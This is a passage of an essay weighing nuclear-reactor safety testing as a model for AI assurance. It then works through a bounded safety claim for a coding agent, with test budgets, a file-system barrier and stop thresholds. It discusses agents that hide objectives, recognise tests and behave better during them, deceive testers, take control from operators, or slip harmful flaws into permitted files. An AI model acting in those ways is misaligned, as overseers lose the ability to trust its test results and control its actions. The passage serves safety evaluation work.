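Optimists can point to the reactor codes, which failed the Semiscale tests in 1970. By 1988, researchers had corrected enough errors for the NRC to accept realistic versions. AI researchers can run an experiment in days instead of years, plant faults on purpose and repeat a failure exactly. They can also limit what a system can do without understanding its goals. For example, an agent without a bank password cannot make a payment, and engineers know how to test password systems.

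The strongest objection is that AI systems change while researchers study them, whereas the behaviour of steam stayed the same for reactor engineers. A method that finds hidden objectives in this year's AI systems may fail on next year's, and the developers who improve the tests are also making systems that are better at recognising them. Reactor engineers could also cause a real loss of coolant in a small reactor and then move to larger ones. AI developers have no obvious way to run a small version of a system taking control from its operators, because a system weak enough to test safely may behave differently from one strong enough to succeed.

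Much of this disagreement depends on whether dangerous behaviour would first appear in minor, visible forms. If it would, logs, incident reports and tests should give a warning, as records of small leaks could have done before Three Mile Island. The incidents of 2026 support this view, because the agents made little effort to hide. But investigators are most likely to find clumsy incidents, so the number of subtle ones is unknown. The optimistic case is convincing for failures that leave a trace and do limited damage, but nobody has yet found an equivalent of the small-reactor test for a system that could deceive its testers.

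### A claim that might qualify

A company could make a much narrower claim about a coding agent:

*For 90 days, this version of the system, fixing bugs in 50 named software projects, will try to change a file outside its assigned folder in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, and will succeed in fewer than 1 in 10 million.*

The computer's file system can record every attempt, so nobody has to interpret the agent's intentions. The company would write down the pass criteria before any test.

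To support the first number, it would run the agent on 300,000 tasks rebuilt from its records of past bugs, with the same tools as in real work, and require zero attempts. That result would give an upper bound of 1 in 100,000, which leaves a tenfold margin for differences between the tests and real work. At a dollar a task, the tests would cost $300,000. However, the bound is an average across the 50 projects. Each project would have only 6,000 tasks, enough to show a rate below 1 in 2,000 for that project. Any claim about other projects would be an extrapolation.

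The second number depends on a barrier, a setting that makes the computer refuse any change outside the folder. Testers would make 3,000 varied attempts to get past it. If all fail, the upper bound is 1 in 1,000, and multiplying the two limits gives 1 in 10 million:

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

Multiplying is safe only if 1 in 1,000 also holds as a limit for the attempts the agent would make. It would not hold if the agent tried only after finding a hole in the barrier. The testers should therefore include skilled people and AI systems at least as capable as the agent, all told to look for holes. Three thousand repetitions of one trick would count as little more than one attempt. Since every copy of the agent faces the same barrier, the company would also keep backups on a separate system that no agent can reach, and practise restoring them.

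The company would then check the test results against real use. Over a million tasks, the test result predicts at most about 10 attempts and the claim allows 100. The company could therefore agree in advance to stop at 30 attempts, or at the first one that succeeds. A rate well above the prediction would suggest that the agent had behaved better during testing because it recognised the tests, or that the rebuilt tasks were unrealistic. Outside reviewers would choose some of the tasks and rerun them on the same version of the agent. The claim would lapse if the company changed the agent, its tools or the barrier.

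An argument like this could meet every condition except a well-understood mechanism, which the earlier cases suggest is helpful but not necessary. However, the argument covers only where the agent writes, so the agent could still put a harmful flaw into a file it is allowed to change, and the log would record that as ordinary work.
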